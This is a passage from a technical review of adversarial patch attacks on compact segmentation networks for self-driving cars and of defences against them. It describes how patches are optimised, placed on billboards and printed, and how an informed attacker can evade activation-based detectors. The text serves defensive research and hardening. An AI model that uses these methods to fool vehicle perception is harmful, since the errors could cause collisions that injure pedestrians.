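| Pedestrian to nearest class | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.26 |
| Car to nearest class | 0.86 → 0.45 | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.30 |

DDRNet lost the least mIoU to untargeted patches, yet it lost the road completely. ICNet kept most of the road but lost nearly all of the sidewalk. **A network that ranks first by mIoU may rank last on the class that the planner depends on.**

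Patches that had to work on every image did less damage:

| Attack meant for all images | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to sidewalk | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.37 | 0.98 → 0.12 |
| Sidewalk to nearest class | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.52 |
| Pedestrian to nearest class | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

The group counts only the road attack on DDRNet as a success, although BiSeNet also lost well over half of its road IoU. Pedestrian segmentation degraded much less. Pedestrians' positions and poses vary between images, which makes them hard to target with a single pattern, whereas the road fills roughly the same part of every frame.

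A real poster falls between these two cases because it stays at one site and an attacker can optimise it for the views from an approaching car. Nobody appears to have tried the class-specific attacks in that setting.

Untargeted patches also affect classes unevenly. While training patches for the three PIDNets, Shekhar and colleagues found that accuracy fell little for sky and vegetation. For road and sidewalk, it fell sharply in the small and large versions but less in the medium one. In one example, the patch made PIDNet-L label part of the middle of the road as sidewalk. Each network therefore needs its own per-class scores, even when it shares a design with others.

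### From the simulator to the street

The group next used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and placed billboards measuring 3.75 × 7.5 m at three sites in a virtual town. After briefly retraining the networks on simulated images, it optimised each patch and attached it to the billboard inside the simulator, so that perspective and rendering altered the patch as they would any other object.

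A simulator gives the exact positions of the camera and billboard. The group used these positions to develop what it calls a scene-specific attack, which replaces random placement with the correct perspective for each view. The attack converts points on the billboard to camera coordinates and then projects them onto the image. An attacker would need a comparable digital model of the real site.

Against a random pattern on a single billboard, the scene-specific patches lowered mIoU by 2 to 13 points, or 5.7 on average across the three networks and three sites. The worst cases were BiSeNet at one site (44% to 31%) and DDRNet at another (62% to 49%). Patches optimised without random changes did much more damage than EOT patches when pasted into Cityscapes images, cutting DDRNet to 9% at the largest size. On CARLA's billboards they cost at most 2 points. **A digital patch test without EOT is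 therefore no guide to what a printed copy would do.**

Adding a second billboard of the same size raised the average loss from scene-specific patches, compared with random patterns, only from 5.7 points to 7.2. Rossolini and colleagues report that it made the attack much stronger, which holds in some scenes but not on average. Accurate perspective became much more important with two billboards, because two patches optimised with random placement caused an average loss of only 1 point.

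The drop from Cityscapes to CARLA comes partly from how the results were measured. The CARLA scores include the billboard itself, and some of the 19 classes are rare or absent and score zero, which makes losses in the other classes count for less. The billboards may also have looked small. CARLA's default camera has a 90° field of view, which gives a focal length of 1,024 pixels for an image 2,048 pixels wide. That is about half the focal length of a typical Cityscapes-style camera, so a billboard at the same distance would appear about half as wide.

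For the street test, the group drove around its city with an action camera on the dashboard and collected 1,000 images. It used them to optimise a 200 × 400 patch against ICNet, then printed the patch as a 1 m × 2 m poster. The poster changed the labels in a considerable area around it, while a random poster of the same size did not. Distant parts of the scene kept their labels, and the effect grew as the car approached.

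Nobody had labelled these images by hand, so the group couldn't calculate mIoU. Instead, it covered the poster with white pixels in each frame, ran ICNet again, and calculated the percentage of labels outside the poster that differed. In most of the more distant frames, this was under 15%. The measure shows how much the poster changed the output, but not whether ICNet's original labels were correct.

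### How large the poster looks

Distance explains much of the poster's weakness. For a flat object facing the camera,

size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size / distance

Assuming a focal length of 2,260 pixels and a full Cityscapes frame, the poster's 1 m height covers 2,260 × 1 / 20 = 113 pixels at 20 m, and its 2 m width covers 226.

| Distance | Poster in the image | Share of frame |
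|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 45 × 90 | 0.2% |
| 20 m | 113 × 226 | 1.2% |
| 15 m | 151 × 301 | 2.2% |
| 11 m | 205 × 411 | 4.0% |
| 7.5 m | 301 × 603 | 8.7% |

The poster looks as large in the image as the smallest single patch from the Cityscapes tests only once the car is within 15 m. It would match the largest at 7.5 m, but a roadside poster is partly out of view by then. If its centre is 4 m to the side of the camera's line of sight, its outer edge is 5 m from that line. The edge leaves the image when 2,260 × 5 / distance exceeds 1,024 pixels, half the image width, which happens at 11 m. Such a poster never looks much larger than a 200 × 400 patch, and it looks narrower if it faces the road instead of the oncoming car.

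Fine detail also disappears with distance. Each of the poster's 200 × 400 printed squares is 5 mm wide. At 50 m, one camera pixel covers 22 mm and averages about 20 squares. At 11 m, each pixel covers about one square. Nesti and colleagues found in CARLA that patches worked best at about this ratio. The poster was therefore best suited to a distance of about 11 m, just before it left the frame.

A bigger poster, the size of the billboards in CARLA, covers 300 × 600 pixels at 28 m with the same camera.

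### Whether printed patches are a practical threat

*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* questions the practical relevance of such attacks in its abstract, because they did much less damage outside the digital tests. The street result supports some doubt, since a poster small enough to carry under one arm did not make ICNet mislabel the whole scene.

The test was too small to support a general conclusion. It used one network, one optimised poster and a location near the laboratory. Both papers mention the cost of printing and the difficulty of finding a quiet corner where the network works well. The group couldn't use its stronger scene-specific attack because it had no geometric model of the street. It also didn't try to remove a particular class, and it tested only one poster at a time. In the supplement, Nesti and colleagues note that the poster was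 smaller than billboards people can legally put up, and that such attacks could be a real threat.

The attack setup may also partly explain the effect's limited reach. Shrestha and colleagues compared a roof decal meant for all vehicles with decals fitted to single images, both with printable colours and tested on SegFormer-B0. On 24 simulated images, the general decal removed 3.0% of the vehicle pixels outside its own edges, while the fitted ones removed 26.2%. The 26.2% is an upper bound because the fitted decals didn't have to survive simulated printing. Still, the same network can look resistant or fragile depending on how many situations one pattern must cover, so it is easier to attack a single junction than to make a poster that works everywhere.

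No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a printed patch against a compact segmentation network on a road. Shrestha and colleagues attacked a compact network, SegFormer-B0, but only in simulation. The success rate of their decal, viewed from almost directly above, fell with distance from 69.1% at 19–30 m to 3.6% at 50–63 m. Their physical test used printed decals on two toy vehicles, and they scored the photographs with RetinaNet, an object detector. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of altitudes succeeded.

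Other tests with printed patches involve detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels:

- *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested patches printed on coated paper, on and around real vehicles, from heights of about 40 m and 60 m. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the patches were much less effective in print than in digital images.
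- *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a pedestrian wearing a patch on a sheet of A4 paper. The detector found the person with over 90% confidence when the paper was blank, but missed them completely when it carried the patch.
- Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, put printed patches under traffic lights and made detectors report red lights as green, with demonstrations in a laboratory and a test area.

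The two ground-level attacks succeeded with fairly small patches, but their task was easier. In each, the patch was on or right beside its target and had to change one decision about that object, whereas the Sant'Anna poster had to change thousands of labels some distance away.

A patch worn by a pedestrian might also work against segmentation, and the usual scoring could miss the effect. If the score leaves out the pixels under the patch, it also leaves out part of the pedestrian. Testers who put a patch on an object should score the whole object and compare the result with that for a plain sheet of the same size.

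For road layout, the closest recent evidence comes from *online map construction*, in which a network draws lane and road boundaries from camera images. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) used an image generator to find plausible changes to the road surface that mislead the network. The team then copied the main shapes by hand in sidewalk chalk on a closed road, and the network's predictions shifted in the intended direction. Chalk can't reproduce fine pixel patterns, so the attack must have relied on large shapes, which a camera can still resolve from further away. It is unknown whether similar markings would fool DDRNet, which so easily failed to identify the road in the digital tests.

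A more convincing street test would use a billboard-sized patch optimised for one site, target the road or pedestrian class, and include DDRNet or PIDNet as well as ICNet. Researchers would have to label the recorded frames by hand to measure the IoU of each class at each distance.

The test would also need many independent attempts. If an attack fails n times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 21 failures with toy vehicles, the limit is 13.3%, so an attack that works one time in ten could have gone unnoticed. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 failures in a row. Consecutive frames from one drive share the same poster, light and street, so a thousand of them may amount to little more than one independent attempt.

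## Hardening a compact network within its time and memory budget

A developer can harden a compact network by training it differently or by adding a defence that runs on the vehicle. Training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the hardened network needs no more memory and runs no slower. However, it takes longer to train and is usually less accurate on clean images. A run-time defence can leave the weights unchanged, but at 30 frames per second, the defence and the network together have only 33 milliseconds to process each frame.

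### What adversarial training costs

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the most harmful change to each image that the perturbation budget allows:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

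Developers can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with a few steps of PGD against the current weights. They update the weights on the perturbed images, then attack the next batch. Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. An attack of k steps therefore multiplies the computation needed for training by about k + 1, as Croce and colleagues note. A network that normally trains in two days needs about twelve with a five-step attack.

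Croce and colleagues reduced this computation by starting the backbone from ImageNet classifiers that had already been through adversarial training, instead of the usual ImageNet classifiers without it. They gave the remaining layers random weights, as usual. The table shows their results on PASCAL VOC for UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, trained at 4/255 and attacked with SEA. The cost column is the number of epochs (passes over the training images) multiplied by k + 1.

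| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost in ordinary epochs | Clean mIoU | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

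With five attack steps, training for 50 epochs from a robust backbone worked about as well as training for 300 from an ordinary one, a sixfold reduction. On the more varied ADE20K dataset, the reduction was fourfold. Neither figure includes the training needed to harden the ImageNet classifier, which a developer can skip only if someone has already published a robust classifier with the same backbone. Croce and colleagues note that robust classifiers now exist in many designs and sizes. This helps developers who use BiSeNet on ResNet-18 more than those who use ENet or ICNet, whose backbones are custom-made.

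Training in the first row kept the clean score high but produced no robustness, which suggests that the training was too weak. A developer who saw the same result with a small network such as PIDNet-S might decide that the network was too small, when a longer run or a better start would have worked. The digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues that really were too small gave every image the same label, so a collapse in the clean score points to a lack of capacity.

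With five-step training from a robust backbone, UPerNet lost only about two points of clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC. On ADE20K, the hardened network scored 31.7% on clean images, about five points below a network that had gained no useful robustness. The same recipe was much less effective for PSPNet on ResNet-50, which scored 68.9% on clean PASCAL VOC images, 47.7% at 4/255 and 11.2% at 8/255. The backbones are similar in size, with about 26 million parameters in ResNet-50 and 29 million in ConvNeXt-T, so size explains little of the gap.

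### Training on perturbed images only

Developers often mix clean and perturbed images in each training batch to preserve accuracy on clean images. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that this mixing eliminated nearly all the robustness. They trained PSPNets on Cityscapes with a perturbation budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, and compared them with two published networks trained on batches that were half clean and half perturbed. One of their attacks, CIRA+, raises the usual loss while pushing the backbone's features in a random direction. The last column shows the worst result from five attacks on each image, averaged over the images.

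| Training | Clean mIoU | 120 steps of PGD | 120 steps of CIRA+ | Worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Half perturbed, PGD | 69.0% | 14.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Half perturbed, DDC-AT | 71.7% | 14.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All perturbed, PGD | 42.5% | 11.3% | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| All perturbed, CIRA+ | 54.9% | 11.0% | 12.3% | 9.6% |

CIRA+ shows that the half-and-half networks have almost no robustness, though they look like the better choice under PGD alone. Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesize that mixed batches teach the network to mask the gradients PGD follows. Halmosi and colleagues later re-tested a larger set of networks and saw the same collapse in robustness.

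Training on only perturbed images lowered clean mIoU by 20 to 32 points, and the remaining 10% is roughly the Cityscapes score of a baseline that ignores the image. The results are a good reason to distrust mixed batches, but they don't provide a network usable for driving at this budget. Training was also long. The PGD version's final weights came from epoch 487 with a three-step attack, which is equivalent to about 1,950 ordinary epochs.

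More recent work has returned to the mixture. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, add the loss on clean images to the loss on perturbed ones. Their method, EroSeg-AT, changes which pixels the training attack concentrates on. It begins with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below a threshold, and raises that threshold at every step t:

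τₜ = 1 − (1 − 0.8) · e^(−0.8t)

The threshold starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 over the next three steps. The attack therefore flips uncertain pixels first, often those at object edges, then their more stable neighbours.

For DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, seven-step EroSeg-AT lowered the clean score from 60.1% to 50.9% and raised the score under 20 steps of PGD from 1.5% to 25.4%. It did better on both than training on plain PGD with the same number of steps, which gave 46.7% and 21.9%. But the tests were weak. When the number of PGD steps rose from 10 to 20, the hardened network's score fell from 33.1% to 25.4%, and it would probably fall further with more steps. The gain is unproven because EroSeg-AT's networks have not been tested against CIRA+ or SEA, the kinds of attack that revealed the weakness of earlier mixed training.

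None of the networks in these experiments is compact. Song and colleagues used ResNet-50. The smallest backbone that Croce and colleagues used, ViT-S, has about 22 million parameters, nearly four times as many as the entire small BiSeNet and about 60 times as many as ENet. Nobody appears to have published an adversarially trained ENet, ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet or PIDNet that has withstood a strong attack. A developer has to train one of these networks to find out whether its capacity is sufficient.

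### Learning from a robust teacher

A lightweight network may do better if it learns from a large robust one, a method called robust distillation. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) motivates the method by the small network's limited capacity, which can hold back direct adversarial training.

In ordinary knowledge distillation, the small network (the student) learns to match the class probabilities of a large one (the teacher) as well as the correct labels. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how the robust version puts perturbed images into the term that compares the two. Leaving out a setting that softens the probabilities, the student minimises

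(1 − α) · L(S(x), y) + α · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x + δ) )

where S and T are the probabilities from student and teacher, and α sets the balance between the two terms. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

For a pixel at the edge of a pedestrian, the teacher might assign probabilities of 0.7 to pedestrian, 0.2 to building and 0.1 to road, given the clean image. If the attack makes the student swap the first two values, the divergence is 0.63. Training pushes the student to match the teacher's output even when its own input is under attack. The teacher's probabilities also show that the pixel is ambiguous, so the student doesn't waste capacity learning to classify it with certainty.

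Distillation adds nothing to the network on the vehicle, but training takes more computation. The developer must first harden a teacher or find one that is already hardened, then run it on every image in addition to computing the attack steps.

The evidence comes from image classifiers. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its distilled students consistently beat adversarially trained networks of the same design. *ProARD* (2025) notes that most distillation methods produce one student per run, so a developer who needs several sizes has to repeat the process. It instead trains one adjustable network that contains many robust students, which would suit a company that needs networks for several chips.

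A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tested a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 and found that students became more robust when a larger share of the perturbations that fooled them also fooled the teacher. Very confident teachers made training unstable. The paper proposes giving more weight to images whose perturbations transfer from student to teacher. A developer should therefore try more than one teacher instead of choosing the one with the best robustness score.

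A robust teacher is harder to find for street scenes. Croce and colleagues' robust UPerNets were trained on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, whose classes differ from the 19 in Cityscapes. Halmosi and Jelasity's all-perturbed PSPNets were trained on Cityscapes, but their clean scores are only 42% to 55%, so a student would learn many wrong labels from them. The first step is probably to train a robust UPerNet on Cityscapes. Its size would not be a problem, because only the student has to run in the car.

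### Growing a small network, or converting a robust one

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked in *GRAPE* whether a network becomes more robust if it grows during adversarial training. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so this too is a classification result. Each of the eight residual blocks began with a quarter of its usual inner channels. At regular intervals, the method widened one block by a factor of 4^(1/10), or about 15%, so a block needed ten steps to reach its normal width. The new channels started with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them didn't abruptly change the network's output.

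GRAPE chooses which block to widen by estimating how many independent directions each block's output uses on perturbed images. It takes the singular values of the output features, which measure how much the features vary in each direction, scales them to sum to 1, and computes the exponential of their entropy. Two values of 0.5 give 2.0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. GRAPE then divides this estimate by the number of inner channels in the block and widens the block with the highest ratio, where few channels carry a lot of variation.

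| Training | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 100% | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Growth only | 75% | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Stabilisation only | 100% | 81.7% | 56.1% |
| Growth in a fixed order, with stabilisation | 100% | 82.5% | 56.5% |
| GRAPE (guided growth with stabilisation) | 79% | 82.4% | 56.9% |

According to its abstract, GRAPE gains 5.2 points over ordinary adversarial training, with 21% fewer parameters. But 4.4 of those points come from stabilisation alone, an existing technique that perturbs the weights slightly during training to make the network less sensitive to small weight changes. Growth adds 0.9 of a point. It also saves parameters but not time, because GRAPE performs about as many operations as the full ResNet-18. The evaluation used only PGD, and differences this small may not hold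 under a stronger attack. Stabilisation is therefore the part for a developer to copy first.

In *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2021) instead start with a network that is already robust and replace its ordinary convolutions with faster ones, without further training.

The method relies on the kernels for one input channel often being similar. In a 3 × 3 convolution from 128 channels to 128, each input channel has 128 kernels of nine weights. An ordinary separable layer replaces these with one kernel, while the generalised layer replaces them with mixtures of g kernels. With the same g for every channel, the generalised layer has 17,536 · g weights, compared with 147,456 in the original. At g = 3, it has 64% fewer weights than the original. At g = 9, it can reproduce the original exactly but is slightly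 larger. Dbouk and Shanbhag give exact algorithms for choosing the best approximation under a limit on either error or complexity.

They report much higher frame rates on real hardware with robustness preserved, again for classifiers. Qaseem and colleagues cite the work as showing that separable layers improve robustness, but it claims only that robustness is preserved. The approach would suit a developer whose hardened network is accurate enough but somewhat too slow. It is unlikely to make a UPerNet fast enough for a small board. The developer also has to repeat the attacks on the converted network, because the approximation changes its weights.

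### Detecting a patch from its activations

Adversarial training at a small budget doesn't prepare a network for a patch, whose pixels can take any value. A patch does have a weakness, though. To change labels some distance away, it usually has to produce unusually strong activations inside the network. Rossolini and colleagues built their Fast Patch Detection Algorithm on this. For each frame, it works as follows:

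1. Take the activations at the first layer where all the network's branches have merged.
2. At each position, keep only the largest absolute value across the channels.
3. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, both measured beforehand on 1,000 clean images.
4. Discard every value below a limit that 99.9% of clean values stay under.
5. Add up what remains, and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a second threshold.

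The detector monitors the layer where the branches merge because an attacker could otherwise work through whichever branch it didn't monitor. This layer also gave the best detection in the trials.

The second step, which keeps only the maximum activation at each position, provides most of the speed. In a layer with 128 channels and 128 × 256 positions, it reduces 4.2 million activations to 32,768. An earlier detector, HyperNeuron, processes all the activations and selects the suspicious ones again for every frame. It added 20% to ICNet's running time and 50% to BiSeNet's. With those increases, a network that only just reaches 30 frames per second would drop to 25 or 20. Rossolini and colleagues describe their own detector's extra time as negligible, but they measured it on data-centre A100 cards. On an embedded board, reading a large feature map back from memory may take relatively longer.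 The stored means and limits take up little space.

On BiSeNet, any threshold within a certain range separated every clean Cityscapes validation image from every patched one. Larger patches did more damage and produced higher sums.

An attacker who knows about the detector can optimise a patch both to cause errors and to avoid strong activations. Rossolini and colleagues tested this with several weightings of the two aims. Patches that kept their activations low were hard to detect but did little more damage than a random pattern, while the most damaging patches were still detected. At the chosen threshold, which produced no false alarms on the clean images, patches between these extremes evaded detection and kept part of their effect.

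The detector therefore limits an informed attacker but does not rule out an attack. How much that helps depends on which errors remain. The detector-aware patches were untargeted, and Rossolini and colleagues measured their effect by mIoU. A patch that removes the road from DDRNet's output could be more dangerous than one that causes more errors elsewhere, but nobody has tested whether such a patch can stay below the detector's threshold.

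Printing also makes detection harder, because a printed patch produces weaker activations than a digital one. For their street test, the group lowered the threshold until the detector flagged 1% of the clean calibration images. The detector missed the poster in earlier frames and flagged it late in the car's approach, when the poster was changing the most labels. Covering the poster with white pixels brought the scores back below the threshold, so the poster very likely caused the high scores.

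At 30 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm about every three seconds. The rate on the dashboard camera used in the test could be quite different, because the calibration images came from Cityscapes.

### EGRNet's alarm

EGRNet, which has 0.46 million parameters and scores 65.28% on Cityscapes, comes with an even simpler detector. Qaseem and colleagues compute the norm of the edge-sharpening module's output, which is the square root of the sum of all squared activations. They measured the norm's mean and standard deviation on clean training images. The detector flags an image if its norm is more than two standard deviations above or below that mean.

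Calculating the norm adds little computation. It takes about 1.6 million multiplications, one for each of the 192 × 64 × 128 values in the module's output, compared with 5 billion for the network itself.

Flagging every frame whose norm lies more than two standard deviations from the mean causes too many false alarms. If the norms of clean frames follow a normal distribution, this threshold flags 4.6% of them, or about 1.4 a second at 30 frames per second.

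| Alarm limit | Clean frames that trip it | False alarms at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 1.4 per second |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | one every 12 seconds |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.006% | one every 9 minutes |

In practice, alarms would come in bursts because consecutive frames look alike. A tunnel or low sun could keep the alarm on for minutes, so requiring several alarms in a row would do little to prevent false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

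Qaseem and colleagues tested the alarm on nine kinds of attack, including FGSM, PGD and a patch, and summarised the detections and false alarms in a single confusion matrix. They acknowledge that tuning the threshold better could reduce the false-alarm rate. They didn't test an attacker who tries to keep the norm near its usual value. This looks easier than evading Rossolini and colleagues' detector, because the attacker has only one number to control.

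A single norm is also an insensitive way to detect a patch. If a patch triples the activations at 2% of the positions, the sum of squares rises by 16% and the norm by less than 8%, which ordinary variation between scenes could easily hide. A detector that counts extreme values could find 2% of the positions above a limit that only 0.1% normally exceed.

The paper concludes that EGRNet shows strong resilience to attacks. Its evidence is about detection, however, and an alarm doesn't restore the correct labels.

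### Cleaning or altering the input

Another option is to remove the perturbation before segmentation. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, built a small purifier for LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Their system arranges the distances as an image and segments it with LENet, a compact network of about 4 million parameters. The purifier has about 50,000 parameters. In each of five rounds, a small convolutional network removes what looks like a perturbation, and a correction step keeps the result close to the measured distances and smooth along each row.

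On the SemanticKITTI dataset, their strongest attack lowered the IoU from 64.7% to 41.7%, and the purifier raised it back to 57.5%. They report that the purifier consistently recovers over 60% of the lost IoU, but their figures show 69% to 74% on SemanticKITTI and 57% to 59% on a second dataset, SemanticPOSS. The purifier beat adversarial retraining on average, but not for every class. For cars in SemanticPOSS under a medium attack, retraining gave an IoU of 67.1% and the purifier 54.7%.

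They also ran the system on a vehicle with a Jetson Orin computer. The new scenes had no labels, so they compared the output with LENet's output on clean data. A perfect recovery would therefore score 100%. The purifier raised the score from 43.7% to 54.1% under the weakest attack and from 32.5% to 40.1% under the strongest. It recovered only 11% to 18% of the loss, much less than on the datasets. LENet had not been trained on data from this sensor, which probably made the task harder.

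The purifier may need more computation than its small parameter count suggests, because it has to work at full resolution. On a camera frame of 1,024 × 512 pixels, one pass through 50,000 weights applied at full resolution takes about 26 billion multiplications, five times as many as EGRNet needs for the whole segmentation. A LiDAR image of 1,024 × 64 positions needs an eighth of that. Anyone adapting the idea to a camera would need to time it before relying on the small parameter count.

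The attacks were also computed on the segmentation network without the purifier. An attacker who knows about the purifier can compute gradients through both. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers have tested earlier denoising defences for segmentation only with limited attacks, and that stronger tests have broken similar defences for classifiers.

Randomised input transformations show how such a defence can fail. Arnab and colleagues randomly applied JPEG compression, blur, colour shifts or greyscale conversion to each image before DeepLab v2 processed it. These changes barely affected accuracy on clean images, and perturbations computed without them did much less damage. An attack fits its perturbation closely to the exact image, so randomly changing the image makes the perturbation less effective.

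They then let the attacker account for the transformations using expectation over transformation, the method that patch designers use, which here averaged the gradient over ten random transformations at each step. Averaging tends to cancel the parts of the gradient that are specific to one transformation and keep the part that works for all of them. JPEG compression can't be differentiated, so the attack ignored it on the backward pass.

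Against this attack, JPEG compression and blur helped only marginally, and the colour changes didn't help at all. Keeping the choice of transformation secret wouldn't help much either, since perturbations computed for random grey conversion also worked fairly well against the other transformations. A random transformation may still stop an attacker who doesn't know about it, but compressing and decompressing every frame would take time on an embedded board, and the benefit disappears once attackers learn of the defence.

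### Guarantees instead of tests

The evidence for all the defences so far is that known attacks fail against them. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no perturbation up to a stated size can change a pixel's predicted label. The proof therefore also covers attacks not yet invented, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted label is correct.

One way to obtain such a proof is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, the limit on how fast its output can change. If the winning class at a pixel leads the next by a margin m, the label can't change while the total size of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes) stays below

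m / (√2 · L)

With m = 0.5 and L = 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.35 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing all 6.3 million values of a Cityscapes frame by 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, gives a total size of 9.8, nearly 28 times the radius. The guarantee in this example would therefore not cover such a change. It would cover a faint change confined to a small part of the image, but most patches are not faint enough.

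*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses networks of this kind and describes the result as the first certifiably robust segmentation compatible with real-time use. Certification takes little computation because the limit on L is built into the network. The paper acknowledges that these networks struggle to match the performance of the best networks certified by randomised smoothing.

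Randomised smoothing runs an ordinary network on many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote at each pixel. How far a small perturbation could shift the vote can then be bounded statistically, with a chosen high probability that the bound holds. Processing time grows with the number of copies, so a network that manages 30 frames per second would need more than three seconds to process 100 copies of one frame.

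A Lipschitz network is therefore the only certified option that might run in real time on a vehicle. A developer would still have to time it on the intended board and compare its score on clean images with PIDNet's or DDRNet's.

### Which options to try first

The order below starts with defences that take no time on the vehicle.

1. **Train on perturbed images only.** Use the largest version of the network that meets the frame rate, and start from a robust ImageNet backbone if one exists. Two attack steps at 1/255 or 2/255 are a sensible first trial, since a small budget asks less of a small network. Add the weight stabilisation that did most of the work in GRAPE. Test the result with SEA and CIRA+ before judging it.
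2. **Distil from a robust teacher** if the clean score falls too far. This takes longer to set up, because the developer will probably have to harden a large network on street scenes first.
3. **Convert the convolutions** if the hardened network is good enough but slightly too slow, then repeat the attacks on the compiled version.
4. **Add the patch detector** if printed patches are a concern. Measure its delay on the actual board, and set its threshold using many hours of clean driving with the vehicle's own camera. Then attack the network and the detector together, including with patches that target the road.
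5. **Consider a purifier or a Lipschitz network** only if the earlier steps fall short and there is time left in each frame. Test a purifier with gradients computed through it. Random input transformations are not worth the time they take.

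## Judging what the weakness means for a vehicle or robot

Even a hardened network will mislabel some pixels under a strong attack. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the vehicle or robot's other sensors and the software that uses the labels to control the brakes. These may prevent the error from affecting braking, delay its effect or let it affect braking immediately.

### From a wrong pixel to a wrong action

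Planning software rarely works on the labelled image itself. Other software first converts the labels into a free-space map, a grid seen from above that marks where the machine can drive. With a single camera, it can assume that the ground is flat and work out distance from how far a pixel lies below the horizon:

distance = focal length in pixels × camera height / rows below the horizon

For a camera 1.2 m above the road with a focal length of 2,260 pixels, a pedestrian whose feet appear 108 rows below the horizon is 25 m away. If an attack makes the network label the lowest 18 rows of the pedestrian as road, the distance estimated from the segmentation map rises to 30 m. For a pedestrian 10 m away, the same 18-row error would add only 0.7 m to the estimate.

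The software then combines frames. One common method keeps a score for each cell of the map, equal to the logarithm of the odds that the cell is occupied. Each frame adds log(p / (1 − p)) to the score, where p is the probability of an obstacle given that frame's label. If p is 0.7 when the network reports an obstacle and 0.3 when it reports free road, each frame moves the score up or down by 0.85. If the score is capped at 3.5, five wrong frames in a row turn an established obstacle into free road.

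This filter treats each frame as independent evidence, which is roughly right for camera noise. But a poster that fools the network in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so the filter protects much less against an attack than against noise.

A second sensor can add to the same score. A LiDAR return that puts the probability of an obstacle at 0.9 adds 2.2 per frame, which outweighs the camera's −0.85. This helps with pedestrians and parked cars, but much less when two classes differ only in appearance, such as a road and a sidewalk at the same height.

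Finally, the planner needs time to respond. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car moves 0.46 m per frame, or about 7 m during an error lasting 15 frames. Suppose the network could first label a pedestrian at 25 m, the tracker requires four correct frames before it accepts the object, and the car brakes at 6 m/s², which stops it in 16.1 m.

| Length of the error | Distance lost to the error | Outcome |
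|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | stops 7 m short |
| 15 frames | 6.9 m | stops 0.1 m short |
| 20 frames | 9.3 m | hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h |
| 30 frames | 13.9 m | hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h |

Five more wrong frames can turn a near miss into a collision. mIoU doesn't measure this, because it pools pixels regardless of the order of the frames. A more useful measure is the longest run of wrong frames at the distance where the car has to start braking.

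### Missed obstacles and invented ones

*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) describes an attack that injects electromagnetic signals into the camera and causes both kinds of error in drivable-area segmentation. In some images the network labelled the oncoming lane as drivable, and in others it missed much of the drivable area.

A missed obstacle can cause a crash directly, while a false detection makes the car brake unnecessarily, which is dangerous when another vehicle follows closely. Reducing one risk tends to raise the other. For example, a planner that brakes after a possible obstacle appears in a single frame will miss fewer pedestrians but brake unnecessarily more often.

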